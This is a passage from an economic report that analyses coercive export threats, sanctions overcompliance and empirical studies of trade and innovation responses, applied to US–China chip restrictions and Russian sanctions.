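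2. The hegemon makes each foreign firm a take-it-or-leave-it offer. The firm must meet a demand, such as a payment, a trade restriction or a political concession, or lose access to the input. The firm accepts or refuses.
3. Firms produce and consumers buy.

A firm accepts only if it does at least as well as it would without the input. If V is its profit with access, T is the cost of the demand and V° is its profit without access, the condition is:

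V − T ≥ V°

Suppose a bank earns 100 using the hegemon's payment system and 60 using only a domestic one. The hegemon can demand up to 40, because the bank would refuse any demand that left it with less than 60. Economists call this condition a participation constraint. If the hegemon demands the full 40, the bank accepts, and the hegemon collects all the gains from the relationship without having to cut anyone off.

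The bank's government can foresee this in the first stage. Since the bank will end up with V° anyway, the government wants to make V° as large as possible. If it can improve the domestic system enough that a bank relying on it earns 75, the hegemon can take only 25 and the bank keeps 75.

In the basic version of the model, the government subsidises the domestic payment system and bans the foreign one completely. It does this because payment systems become more useful as more people use them, so each bank that uses the foreign system weakens the domestic one. It loses nothing by doing so, because the hegemon would have taken the gains from the foreign system anyway. Every country does the same, so the hegemon loses its power. All of them, including the hegemon, end up worse off than if no country had been able to coerce the others.

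Clayton and colleagues describe complete decoupling as a stark case. In their general model, governments tend to move away from the hegemon's inputs without necessarily abandoning them. If there are no economies of scale or similar spillovers, and domestic policy cannot affect world prices, a government's best policy is to do nothing, because it cannot improve on the fallback its firms already have. The argument therefore applies best to industries where a domestic alternative gets better or cheaper as more firms adopt it. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), a shorter article by the same economists, includes information technology and AI among these industries.

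### Why a small alternative can remove much of the power

A target does not have to replace the hegemon to escape most of its pressure. In the model, a hegemon that controls a share ω of the foreign supply of an input and withholds it multiplies the cost of the foreign inputs by:

(1 ÷ (1 − ω)) ^ (1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's. Clayton and colleagues use 1.78 for financial services, which are hard to replace, and 6 for other goods and services. With these values the formula gives:

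| Share the hegemon controls | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 1.78 | Cost multiplied by, if σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 47 | 1.8 |
| 85% | 11 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 6 | 1.3 |

For the hard-to-replace input, the first ten-point loss of control matters far more than the second. When control falls from 95% to 85%, other suppliers' share of what the target buys abroad triples from 5% to 15%, which gives the target a starting point for replacing the input. Buyers can also switch to domestic products, so the actual harm would be smaller than an estimate based on these figures alone.

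Clayton and colleagues' main example is Russia, which expanded its domestic payment system and connected to Chinese ones after it seized Crimea in 2014. They think this helps explain why the sweeping financial sanctions imposed after 2022 had a somewhat muted effect.

Such preparation can be hard to see in trade figures. According to *Economic Power in International Trade* (2026), Albert Hirschman, the economist who began this line of research in 1945, thought a country's dependence was a matter of how well it could find other buyers and sellers if trade stopped. But he and most later researchers measured it by how much the countries traded. Under an unenforced restriction, China could go on importing as many American chips as before while developing alternatives that would make losing them much less harmful.

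The steep drop in power may apply less to advanced chips. A domestic industry with 10% of the market gives little protection if it makes only older chips and the programme needs the newest. Clayton and colleagues' claim is also about small and medium-sized economies, which a minor supplier could serve. China's demand is too large for a minor foreign supplier to meet, although it also gives China's own chipmakers more customers.

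### Why a dominant state might limit its own threats

If the fear of coercion drives customers away, the hegemon can gain by promising to coerce less. Suppose the government in the banking example would ban the foreign system, leaving its bank with 75 and the hegemon with nothing. If the hegemon could make a binding commitment never to demand more than 10, the bank would keep 90, the government would have no reason for the ban, and the hegemon would get 10 instead of nothing. Clayton and colleagues suggest that bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the World Trade Organization can help powerful countries make such commitments.

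The equivalent for export restrictions is a believable assurance, which lowers q0 and so gives the target less reason to build substitutes. A suspension that the sender can end at will gives the target little protection.

A sender can also keep its customers dependent by selling cheaply. According to Clayton and colleagues, a country like China may subsidise its manufactured exports because low prices discourage others from building their own factories and so make a later threat to withhold the goods more effective. An American government that wanted to preserve its leverage over Chinese AI would have a similar reason to keep selling chips and say little about cutting off the supply.

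### What changes when the threat is doubtful

The targets in these models do not doubt the threat. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) describes its underlying approach as a full-information model. The later model makes the threat believable by having the hegemon deal with each firm separately. Because each firm is tiny, cutting off one that disobeys costs the hegemon nothing. Cutting off every AI company in China would be expensive for American exporters. That expense is the main reason to doubt an export threat, and the model leaves it out.

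The bank example shows what doubt would change. If the bank thinks there is only a 42% chance that the hegemon would punish a refusal, refusing would leave it with 83.2 on average:

0.58 × 100 + 0.42 × 60 = 83.2

The hegemon can then demand at most 16.8, not 40. Raising V° from 60 to 75 is worth 0.42 × 15, or 6.3, to the bank. As in the substitution condition, this is the chance of enforcement multiplied by the loss that the substitute removes. The incentive to build substitutes is therefore proportional to the chance of enforcement, so doubt reduces it but does not remove it.

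Doubt about punishment also removes the government's reason to ban the foreign system, since a ban would leave the bank with 75, less than the 83.2 it can keep by staying connected. The government would ban the system only if it put the chance of punishment above 62.5%. If the sender rarely enforces its threats, the target will therefore most likely keep buying the foreign input and spend a moderate amount on an alternative.

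### What changes when the target is a great power

The model also has only one hegemon, and Clayton and colleagues leave competition between several hegemons to future work. *Optimal Tariffs with Geopolitical Alignment* (Becko, Grossman and Helpman, 2025) studies two great powers, but they compete for the allegiance of smaller states.

A great power differs from the model's targets in two ways. First, it makes more of what it needs. Clayton and colleagues chart American power over 14 countries in 2019, and China is the least exposed of them. But their estimate puts all goods into one category, so it would not show a severe dependence on a single product such as advanced chips.

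Second, a great power can threaten to retaliate. China's ability to withhold rare earths, for example, lowers the chance that the United States will enforce its restrictions. Suppose a counterthreat cuts q1 from 0.42 to 0.2. A substitute that removes half of the loss now saves only 10 on average and is no longer worth its cost of 15. The threat of retaliation can therefore replace some spending on substitutes. But it also makes deterrence less likely to work, because the penalty for pursuing the programme cannot exceed 20 even if q0 is zero. A target that doubts its counterthreat will always work may want substitutes as well.

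### Other models of dependence

#### Bargaining power

Kooi (2024), in *Power and Resilience*, reaches a similar conclusion from a model of two countries that bargain over a prize, such as territory. Each would lose from a conflict, and the one that would lose less can hold out for more. Before bargaining, one country makes an irreversible investment. If the two have equal bargaining strength, a country that cuts its loss from conflict by 10 gets 5 more in the settlement. A substitute that cuts the loss by 50 is then worth 25, more than its cost of 15, even if the two sides always settle.

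In Kooi's model, private firms build too few substitutes because these strengthen the whole country's bargaining position, while the firm that pays for them earns only its usual return. An unenforced restriction should widen this shortfall because firms can still import better chips, so any increase in substitution may depend on state subsidies. Clayton and colleagues report that Chinese firms increased research after American chip controls, but those controls were at least partly in force.

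Governments in the Clayton model discourage their firms from using the hegemon's input, whereas Kooi argues that a government that wants more domestic capacity should subsidise it directly and not restrict trade to protect it. Kooi's advice suits the target of an unenforced restriction, which can keep importing chips while it pays for new factories. The two recommendations differ partly because of economies of scale. If domestic chips improve only when many companies use them, a subsidy for factories may not be enough.

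Kooi also estimates which American industries would be most valuable to bring home before a war with China over Taiwan. Semiconductors rank first if only trade between Taiwan and the United States collapses. Between 1997 and 2017, the value of bringing production home in the most exposed industries rose more than fivefold. The estimates do not cover China, but it has similar reasons to worry about its foreign chip supply.

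#### Paying to avoid coercion

Becko and O'Connor ask in *Strategic Resilience* how a small country should prepare for pressure from a larger trading partner. The answer depends on how much the two countries disagree about the concession the larger one wants. If their disagreement is moderately small, the small country subsidises equipment that would be useful if trade stopped. If it is moderately large, the small country adds subsidies that are economically costly but prevent the coercion altogether. If the two countries disagree completely or hardly at all, the small country uses subsidies only to get better prices for its trade.

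This pattern is unexpected because the countries furthest apart might seem to have the most reason to prepare. A likely explanation is that a country that would never give in to demands has less need to invest in protection against them, since its partner gains nothing by making them. But a sender that mainly wants to weaken its rival might still cut off exports, and the rival would then need substitutes.

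#### Arming and the low-technology trap

*Geopolitical Frictions and Technology Transfers* (Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues, 2025) models a technological leader's decision whether to share a technology that helps a less advanced country produce both civilian goods and weapons. Each country then divides its resources between civilian goods and weapons. In peace, each consumes its own civilian output. In a conflict, they divide their combined civilian output in proportion to their weapons.

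Suppose the chance of conflict is 80% and the leader's resources are worth 100. If the other country's resources are worth only 5, the leader can expect 68 from keeping the technology to itself and 60 from sharing enough to make the two countries equal, so it refuses to share. If the other country already has 60, the leader can expect 52 without sharing and 60 with it, so it shares. A very poor country puts all its resources into weapons but can't build many, and sharing would remove that limit. When the gap is smaller, the gain from a larger combined output matters more.

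Camacho and colleagues call the result a low-technology trap, because the countries that most need the technology are the least likely to get it. They found in patent data from 1995 to 2018 that technology flowed less often from leaders to less advanced countries when there was conflict or a large gap between them.

A leader of this kind withholds its technology because of the gap and the danger of conflict, whatever the target does with its programme. The target should therefore expect q0 to be high, which favours substitution over restraint. The model does not let the weaker country develop the technology itself. If it did, that country would have an extra reason to do so, because narrowing the gap on its own might make the leader more willing to share.

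### Why substitutes may not defeat the threat

When arguing for substitution, it is easy to overestimate what a substitute will do. In the four-option example, the target preferred going ahead by only 2.2, and several ordinary problems could reverse that preference.

The substitute may be worse than the import. If domestic chips remove only 50% of the loss instead of 60%, the target refrains. The target may also lose something every year if its government makes companies use domestic chips while better foreign ones are still on sale.

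A substitute may also arrive late. If it would remove 60% of the loss but is ready before the cut-off only half the time, it removes 30% on average, which saves 12.6 and does not justify building it. It would have to be ready in time in more than 91% of cases to defeat the threat. An unenforced restriction makes it easier to finish the substitute in time, since the target can still buy foreign machines.

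Finally, the substitute may take resources from the programme. Suppose the chip project hires engineers who would have worked on AI models, reducing B from 20 to 17. Pursuing the programme with a substitute now gives −14.8, slightly worse than the −14 from refraining. Even if the target goes ahead, the threat has made it spend 15 on protection it would not otherwise have needed, although the sender has blocked no shipments.

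The harm to the programme depends on whether money or skilled staff are scarce. A large state can borrow or raise taxes to pay for both projects, but it cannot quickly increase its number of experienced chip designers. If the new chip industry later supplies the programme with cheap hardware, the delay may be temporary.

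## How firms respond: trade, stockpiling and research

The threat game has two decision-makers, the sender and the target, but private firms do most of the trading and much of the investing. Before any government enforces a restriction, an American chipmaker may drop a Chinese customer because it fears a penalty next year, or a Chinese company may order two years' supply because it fears a ban. An announcement alone can therefore increase or reduce trade and research.

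### Why firms give up lawful trade

Overcompliance means giving up trade that no rule in force forbids. Verdier (2023) describes several forms in *Sanctions Overcompliance*. A bank may stop all business with a Russian bank when the rules forbid only certain accounts. A company may drop a customer that is not blacklisted because one of the customer's shareholders is. A European firm may follow American sanctions that do not bind it. Verdier writes mainly about American financial sanctions but thinks much of the analysis may also apply to export controls.

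One cause is legal doubt. Suppose an American equipment maker owns part of a Russian company. The Russian company can lawfully sell to buyers on the American blacklist, but its chief executive is an American, who cannot take part in those sales. It is unclear whether she could convincingly stay out of them while running the company. Several American firms have avoided this problem by leaving Russia.

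Firms also find it hard to predict how officials will enforce the rules. The Commerce Department fined FedEx for delivering packages that contained controlled goods, although FedEx said it carried millions of packages a day and did not know what was in them. In 2022 a federal appeals court upheld Commerce's reading of the law, under which a carrier can be liable without knowing about the violation. Prosecutors may also see working close to the legal line as evasion. Many of the foreign banks that had removed the names of sanctioned parties from payment messages paid large fines, despite arguing that they had already checked the payments.

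Firms may stop lawful trade because they expect restrictions to expand. This reason is the most relevant to a restriction that the sender has only announced. A sale that is lawful today may become illegal before the goods arrive, leaving the seller with a contract it cannot fulfil. Verdier gives the example of a firm that cuts off a Russian bank because the United States might blacklist the bank next. Firms covered by several countries' rules also tend to follow the strictest, and for some customers the legal checks cost more than the business is worth.

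A small risk can be enough to stop a sale. Suppose a supplier would earn 2 from a lawful sale but thinks there is a 5% chance that officials will later treat it as a violation. If the penalty and legal costs would come to 60, the expected loss is 3 and the supplier refuses. Suppliers are easier to deter than the target in the threat game, because each gives up only the profit on a sale, while the target gives up its programme. But if the sale would earn 5, the supplier goes ahead, so suppliers will probably refuse the target's biggest orders last.

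The supplier's 5% most likely comes from penalties the government has imposed under other rules. If the government never punished anyone, its own exporters would eventually stop fearing penalties too.

Bank lending to Russia suggests how large the effect can be. After Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the United States and the European Union barred Western banks from providing new financing to a group of strategic Russian firms. Lending to most other Russian firms remained lawful until 2022, and no rule singled out any currency. Even so, Garofalo, Rosso and Vicquéry (2025) found in *Sanctions and Currencies in Global Credit* that the dollar's share of international bank claims on Russia fell from 65% in 2014 to 25% in 2021. A likely reason is that American prosecutors can reach a dollar payment more easily than a euro one. But the euro's share rose from 20% to 45%, so much of the change was a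 switch of currency rather than a loss of credit.

#### What overcompliance does to the threat

When suppliers leave early, the sender denies the target some supplies without having to enforce its rule. But their departure can also weaken deterrence, because the target loses those supplies whether or not it holds back on investment.

Suppose nervous suppliers have already caused 40 of the 100 that the target stood to lose, leaving the sender only 60 to threaten. With q1 at 0.42 and q0 at 0.14, the expected penalty for pursuing the programme drops from 28 to 16.8. A target with a B of 20 now goes ahead, unless the shortages have also made the programme less valuable. The sender can't easily restore the deterrent by offering assurances, because even if it suspends a rule, it cannot order firms to resume selling.

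### Russian imports under the threat of more sanctions

The most detailed evidence on how a threat affects trade comes from Russia. When Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Western governments and their allies immediately banned many exports to it. They threatened more bans if the war went on, without specifying which goods. Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), in *Threat of Sanctions*, used this threat to separate its effect from that of the bans.

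The researchers combined Russian customs records of individual shipments with a list of the bans imposed by nine authorities: the United States, the EU, Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The customs records use ten-digit product codes, which distinguish very similar goods. The researchers treated each product from each country as a separate trade flow, so the same type of pump from Germany and from Japan would count as two flows. By the end of 2023, the nine authorities had banned about 72,000 flows, 86.6% of them in March and April 2022. The study focuses on what happened as the authorities banned the remaining 13.4%.

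#### Trade that fell before the bans

The later bans took effect in different months, which allowed a staggered comparison. Egorov and colleagues compared each flow with its pre-war level and with other flows in the same month. They removed changes that affected all of a country's exports to Russia, such as closed airspace or a consumer boycott, and changes that affected a product from every country, such as a fall in Russian demand. This left only the changes specific to one country's sales of one product.

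Trade flows that a government banned after April 2022 were already 34% lower, on average, between the invasion of Ukraine and the ban, while the trade was still legal. They were 47% lower after the ban, so most of the decline came before it. Egorov and colleagues think exporters were probably winding down business they expected to lose. Share prices fit this explanation. Leusen, Garretsen and colleagues (2026), in *The Stock Market Effects of the 2022 Russia Sanctions*, found that investors had priced in the risk before the sanctions took effect, and that later expansions had little effect on the market.

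#### Trade that no government ever banned

These exporters were right about the bans. To isolate the effect of the threat, Egorov and colleagues also needed trade flows that exporters had reason to worry about but that no government later banned.

The researchers identified high-risk trade flows by looking at how the nine sanctioning authorities copied one another. Once one authority had banned a product, exporters elsewhere could expect their own governments to follow, but coordination was loose and many never did. The researchers classed a flow as high-risk if at least one authority had banned the product but another sanctioning country could still legally supply it at the end of 2023.

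Among products that an authority first banned in March 2022, the high-risk flows fell by 34% on average, while flows that governments later banned fell by 45% before the bans. The smaller fall for the less likely targets supports the idea that exporters were reacting to the threat.

The results are weaker for the other groups of products. For products first banned in April 2022, which make up 59% of the observations on high-risk flows, the decline lasted only about three months. For products first banned later, the average decline was 20%, but most estimates for individual months were too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The effect was also weaker for products first banned from about May 2023, perhaps because exporters had learned to predict which bans would follow.

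#### The $36 billion total

Egorov and colleagues added up the effects from March 2022 to December 2023. Russia lost $35.96 billion of imports, about as much as it had imported in a month and a half before the war. The high-risk flows account for $23.94 billion of this, or two-thirds. The bans imposed after April 2022 account for $10.96 billion, and the early decline in the flows they covered for another $2.74 billion. Rerouting through third countries appears to have made up about $1.7 billion. (The paper's table prints rerouting as a further loss, but the total adds up only if it was a gain.)

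The threat reduced trade by more in total than the later bans did because it applied to much more trade, although each threatened flow fell by less than a banned one. This doesn't show that threats hurt Russia more than sanctions did, because the total leaves out the direct effect of the bans imposed in March and April 2022, which were the great majority. The total does include the threat's effect on other countries' exports of the products covered by those early bans.

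The threat was credible because exporters could see that previous bans had reduced trade. *Trade Sanctions*, a companion paper by Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues (2025), reports that the banned exports had made up 36% of Russia's pre-war imports by value, and that the sanctioned flows fell by 55%. Russian firms that had relied on them lost 14% of their output. The response to the threat therefore shows the effect a threat can have when the same governments are enforcing similar rules at the same time. The effect should be much smaller for a government that enforces none of its restrictions.

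The months before Russia's invasion of Ukraine more closely resemble an unenforced threat. Western governments were threatening sanctions, yet the trade flows they later banned did not fall relative to others before March 2022. Egorov and colleagues suggest that exporters may have known too little about what the sanctions would cover. Their method would also not detect an effect if fear of sanctions reduced all trade with Russia equally, though they think exporters are unlikely to have expected bans on both simple consumer goods and military electronics.

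The study measures imports, not the Russian government's choices. The threat of more sanctions reduced Russia's supplies but did not persuade it to stop fighting.

### When a threat increases trade

By contrast, the earlier paper *The impact of economic sanctions on international trade* (Afesorgbor, 2019) found that threatened sanctions increased trade between the sender and the target, while imposed sanctions reduced it. The paper covered sanctions between 1960 and 2009 and used a gravity model, which predicts how much two countries will trade from factors such as their size and the distance between them. The same difference appeared in trade in food and medicines. Afesorgbor suggests that firms in both countries may have been stockpiling before the sanctions arrived.

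Both findings can be right, because a threat affects buyers and sellers differently. A factory that imports 10 machine parts a month might respond to a threat by ordering 15 a month for six months to build a reserve of 30. Its imports rise by half, although it produces no more. But if the supplier fears penalties and ships only 5 a month, imports fall by half.

Most of the threats in the period Afesorgbor studied probably posed little risk to sellers. A sale made before a sanction takes effect is normally lawful, and fewer than half of the TIES threats that Morgan and Kobayashi analysed led to a sanction. Buyers could therefore stock up. In 2022, by contrast, exporters to Russia faced a war, a rapidly growing list of bans and a good chance that their own product would be banned next.

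The two studies also measure different things. Afesorgbor measured trade between pairs of countries, while Egorov and colleagues measured changes in a country's exports of one product to Russia relative to its other exports there. If a threat led Russian buyers to stock up equally on everything from Germany, Afesorgbor's method would detect the increase, but Egorov and colleagues' method would cancel it out.

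Once the factory has its reserve of 30, it can cut its orders to 5 parts a month for the next six months and still produce as much as before. Its imports over the full year are unchanged. A study would therefore find that the threat raised trade if it covered only the first half of the year, and that it cut trade if it covered only the second.

Egorov and colleagues looked for stockpiling directly and found none in shipments from the sanctioning countries. They did find signs of it in shipments through eight countries friendly to Russia, including China, Turkey and Kazakhstan. These shipments rose by about 30% (0.26 log points) before any authority had banned the product. But the increase mostly disappeared in a stricter comparison that left out all flows likely to be affected by sanctions, so this evidence of stockpiling is weak.

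The trade growth Afesorgbor found may not be a response to the threats, because governments may be more likely to issue threats in disputes over trade that is already growing.

A suspended chip restriction is probably closer to Afesorgbor's cases than to wartime Russia, because the sales are lawful and the seller wants to make them. But buyers will want to order only so far ahead, because an AI chip loses much of its value when faster ones appear.

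### Research after the 2007 China rule

Trade figures do not show whether firms respond to restrictions by investing in substitutes. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*, studied this using an American rule from June 2007, the "China Military Catch-All Rule". The rule covered goods with both civilian and military uses that could previously be exported to China without a licence. After the rule, exporters needed a licence if they knew, or should have known, that the goods were for military use.

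The rule was narrow on paper, but many firms overcomplied by avoiding any sale that might get them into legal trouble. Smaller exporters in particular had trouble working out how a Chinese buyer was connected to the military.

#### How the comparison works

In July 2006 the Commerce Department published a draft that covered 77 product categories. After hearing from the public, officials reviewed the military uses of each product, how much of it American firms exported and whether China could buy it elsewhere. They dropped 18 categories, including some textile machinery and electrical test meters, and controlled the other 59, which included jet engines, computer-controlled lathes and lasers.

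Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported controlled products before 2007 with firms that had imported only the dropped ones. They followed both groups until 2013.

| Outcome | Change after 2007, relative to importers of dropped products |
|---|---|
| Value of controlled goods imported from the United States | −89.5% |
| Value of controlled goods imported from all countries | −55.4% |
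| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to the controlled goods | +65.1% |
| Other patent applications | +41.6% |
| Inventors named on patent applications | +30.4% |

The affected firms could not fully replace American goods with goods from other countries. They increased many kinds of research, not only research on replacements. Private firms account for most of the increase. The results for state-owned firms are too imprecise to interpret because the sample contains so few of them.

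The underlying changes are smaller than the percentages make them look. The rule raised a firm's chance of reporting any research spending by 3.6 percentage points, from 32% before the rule, and its chance of applying for a patent by 2.8 points, from 12%.

#### The response of Chinese suppliers

Liu and colleagues also examined Chinese manufacturers that supplied the affected firms with products like the controlled ones. These suppliers' patent applications related to the controlled goods rose by 361%, while their other patenting barely changed. This is the study's clearest sign of investment in substitutes, and it fits the theory that a cut-off makes domestic alternatives more valuable.

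However, the increase was from a tiny base. The average supplier went from about 0.02 related applications a year to about 0.09, or one extra application a year for every 14 suppliers. Liu and colleagues also had to identify the suppliers from tax invoices issued in 2014, seven years after the rule. Some firms may have become suppliers only because they had developed good replacements, which would exaggerate the effect.

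#### How firm the results are

The increase in research spending depends on the method. When Liu and colleagues matched each affected firm with a similar unaffected one, spending still rose, but the increase was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The increase in patents still was. When they instead weighted the firms in the comparison group so that earlier trends matched, they still found an increase in the amount spent on research, but not in total patents. Patents related to the controlled goods are the only innovation measure that increased with some statistical confidence in every version, although the evidence was weaker in the last one.

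The number of patent applications that the Chinese patent office later granted also rose. The office is supposed to reject anything already known abroad, so this is some evidence that firms were not just copying foreign designs.

#### What the comparison says about threats

This study compares importers of products that were restricted with importers of products in 18 categories where the government dropped its threatened restrictions after almost a year. Because both groups had been threatened, the results cannot show how either would have behaved without a threat, so they do not measure the effect of a threat that is later dropped.

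Suppose the 2006 draft had frightened both groups into spending 20% more on research, and neither group cut back later. The comparison would remove this increase because it affected both groups equally. To measure the effect of the threat, a researcher would have to compare importers of the dropped products with importers of similar goods that nobody had proposed to control.

Imports of controlled goods were rising slightly before 2007, a possible sign that firms responded to the threat. Liu and colleagues think the rise could reflect anticipation, which would fit the stockpiling explanation, but it is too small to prove much.

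Officials also did not choose the dropped products at random. If they dropped some because China could buy them elsewhere, importers of those products had less reason to look for replacements, regardless of the rule. Differences between the products could then explain part of the difference in research.

### Research after China's 2010 rare-earth restrictions

China has also restricted exports. In 2009 it mined 98% of the world's rare earths. In July 2010 it cut its export quota for the second half of the year by 72%, and that September it halted shipments during a dispute with Japan. Prices outside China rose to between 10 and 45 times their earlier level, depending on the element. China removed the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

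In *Trade and Industrial Policy in Supply Chains* (2025, revised March 2026), Alfaro, Fadinger and colleagues studied the manufacturers that used these metals. They rated each industry's exposure by how much of each element it needed, including through its suppliers, and how hard that element was to replace. They then counted patents for using rare earths more efficiently or doing without them. For example, the Korean company Daesung Electric applied for a patent on a position sensor that needed no rare-earth magnet, citing the recent price increase.

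Outside China, an industry that was one standard deviation (a typical gap between industries) more exposed had 7.4% more of these patents after the restrictions, and its exports grew 0.35 percentage points a year faster. Neither effect appeared clearly in China, where manufacturers still had plenty of rare earths. The export gain was strongest in Europe and Japan. The main estimate for the United States was small and could not be distinguished from zero.

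These figures compare more exposed industries with less exposed ones, so they do not show that the restrictions made the world outside China richer. In a model Alfaro and colleagues fitted to the data, innovation offset almost all of the considerable losses that other countries would have suffered if technology had stayed the same.

Much of the response came from users who found ways to use less of the rare earths. New supply came slowly, and the mines that expanded outside China ran below their planned capacity. A Chinese AI company short of chips can respond similarly by finding ways to train models with less computing power. The comparison has limits, because most products contain only tiny amounts of rare earths, while chips are one of the largest expenses in training an AI model.

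The 2010 restrictions were enforced, and the high prices gave every user an immediate reason to economise. An announcement alone could change firms' behaviour only by making them fear a future shortage. Alfaro and colleagues argue that such fear also played a part in 2010, because the strong response suggests firms expected the restrictions to last or return.

The surge in patents on the main rare-earth technologies disappeared once China's restrictions ended in 2015. Users still had good reason to prepare for shortages, since China had shown that it was willing to cut off supplies, and it imposed new restrictions in 2025. Firms may simply have found the easiest savings by the time the restrictions ended, but the pattern fits the view that actual shortages drive research more than fear of future ones.

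### Does more research mean better technology?

A country that loses imports can fall behind in technology even as its research spending and patents rise, because imports bring knowledge as well as goods. Engineers learn from the foreign machines they use and the components they take apart. The model of the world economy in *Trade War and Technology Rivalry* (Ma, Wang and Zhu, 2025) includes this source of knowledge.

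In their model, an American export control has two effects on China. Chinese firms face less American competition at home, so they can earn more from their inventions and have a reason to do more research. But China also imports fewer American goods, so it gains less of the knowledge that comes with them. American firms lose too, because they have fewer customers to pay for their research.

The result depends on how much knowledge spreads through trade. Ma and colleagues estimated this from patent citations, which show whose inventions later inventors built on. They found that a 10% increase in trade leads to about 3% more citations.

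They then simulated a 30% American tax on exports to China in six broad industries that make goods with military uses. The changes in China were:

| Industry | Research | Technology |
|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | +0.8% | −0.9% |
| Rubber and plastics | 0.0% | −1.2% |
| Computers and electronics | −1.2% | −2.2% |
| Electrical equipment | 0.0% | −1.1% |
| Machinery | +0.4% | −0.7% |
| Other transport equipment | +7.2% | +0.8% |

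Research rose in half of the industries, but technology fell in all of them except transport equipment, and with a 100% tax it fell there too. Computers and electronics, the industry closest to advanced chips, lost the most technology and did less research. In the United States, both research and technology declined in all six industries. Real income fell by 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States. In a 2026 version of the paper, Ma and colleagues again conclude that the controls slow technological progress in both countries.

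This is compatible with the study of the 2007 rule. Liu and colleagues counted research spending and patents, while Ma and colleagues estimated the technology a country ends up with, including what it learns from abroad. A firm that spends more on research after losing its best machines may still be worse off. Sales at the firms affected by the 2007 rule fell by 3.4%, and Liu and colleagues leave open whether the extra research made those firms more productive.

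The rare-earth case is harder to reconcile with this pattern, because productivity outside China grew faster in the more exposed industries. The type of export probably explains some of the difference. Manufacturers learn much less from raw metal than from advanced machines, so they lost little knowledge when the rare-earth shipments stopped.

Ma and colleagues' figures are simulations of long-run outcomes, and their industries are too broad to isolate AI chips. The model also does not include threats, so in it a restriction that stopped no shipments would leave technology unchanged in both countries. If suppliers overcomplied, however, trade would fall and China would lose some of the knowledge it gains through trade, even though the United States had enforced nothing. China might also do more research out of fear while still learning from American imports, but none of these studies has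 measured that combination.

### The studies side by side

| Study | Threatened or enforced? | Outcome | Size | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egorov and colleagues, *Threat of Sanctions* | Threatened, while the same governments enforced many other bans | Russian imports, 2022–2023 | $36 billion lost, two-thirds of it from flows that were only under threat | The effect of a threat from a sender that enforces nothing |
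| Afesorgbor | Both, compared with each other | Trade between sender and target, 1960–2009 | Threats raised trade and imposed sanctions reduced it | Whether stockpiling caused the rise |
| Liu and colleagues | Enforced, compared with a threat that the sender dropped | Research by Chinese firms and their suppliers | Research spending up 49.1%, patents up 41.3%, suppliers' related patents up 361% | The effect of the threat itself |
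| Alfaro and colleagues | Enforced from 2010 to 2015 | Patents and exports of industries outside China | 7.4% more patents and 0.35 points faster export growth for each standard deviation of exposure | Whether firms would innovate without a shortage |
| Ma and colleagues | Enforced, in a simulation | Research, technology and income in both countries | Real income down 0.39% in China and 0.06% in the United States | How firms react to a threat that leaves trade open |

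## Rules published and then suspended

Since 2018, the United States and China have published several technology restrictions and then held off enforcing them, including two that they suspended in the same trade deal. There are few cases and no comparison group, so most of the evidence comes from the timing of the responses.

| Restriction | Published | Time in force | Held back | Status in December 2026 |
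|---|---|---|---|---|
| American order against ZTE | April 2018 | About three months | July 2018 | Lifted |
| American AI Diffusion Rule | January 2025 | None for its main provisions | May 2025 | Abandoned |
| American Affiliates Rule | September 2025 | Six weeks | November 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |
| China's October controls | October 2025 | Four weeks, for some parts | November 2025 | Suspended until January 10, 2027 |

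### The Affiliates Rule

Until 2025, the Entity List's export restrictions usually did not apply to a listed company's foreign subsidiary if it was legally a separate company. The Bureau of Industry and Security thought that listed companies were setting up new firms to avoid the restrictions, and it had to find and list each one. The Affiliates Rule took effect on September 29, 2025, and was published in the Federal Register (2025) the next day. It extended the restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by listed companies. Exporters would be liable for violations even if they did not know who owned the customer.

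A subsidiary could escape the rule if its listed owners sold enough shares, or it could ask the bureau to change its treatment. But the bureau's stated aim was to stop listed companies from obtaining goods through affiliates. The bureau did not offer to exempt a company that invested less in chips or AI.

The bureau suspended the rule on November 10, 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) does not mention China or set a condition for making the suspension permanent. The rule was to return automatically, unchanged, a year later. On November 9, 2026, the bureau postponed that return to January 10, 2027, again without changing the rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring noted in *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) that the bureau gave no substantive reason. But the new date matched an extension of the trade truce with China.

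According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the suspension covers affiliates of listed companies from every country. So to settle a dispute with China, the United States also gave up a tool against Russian companies that use subsidiaries to get round the blacklist. This suggests that officials cared more about what they could get in exchange for the rule than about the diversion it would stop.

The bureau estimated that the suspension would save exporters 245 licence applications over the year. This small number probably understates how much the rule would have affected trade, because a supplier that drops a doubtful customer never applies for a licence.

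Some firms are preparing for the rule's return. The National Law Review reports that, according to a former bureau official, major companies are already updating their contracts. It is also unclear whether exporters must still investigate customers whose ownership is uncertain. Crowell & Moring tells clients that they must, but the bureau suspended its amendments to the part of the regulations where it had put that duty. A cautious exporter will check anyway. However, the Treasury Department applies a similar ownership test to its own sanctions, so many exporters would be making these checks without the Affiliates Rule. Better checks also don't show that Chinese customers have lost supplies.

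Warnings about the rule may have influenced the Dutch government. On September 30, 2025, it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker whose Chinese owner, Wingtech, was on the Entity List. Court records later showed that American officials had told the Dutch that Nexperia would probably need to replace its Chinese chief executive to be exempt from the rule. China cited the records as proof that the rule had already harmed Chinese companies abroad, according to the research firm Trivium China (2025). The Dutch government said it acted because of serious failings in how Nexperia was run.

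### China's October controls

On October 9, ten days after the Affiliates Rule took effect, China published six notices restricting exports. They covered five more rare earths, rare-earth processing equipment and technology, battery materials, and synthetic diamonds, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

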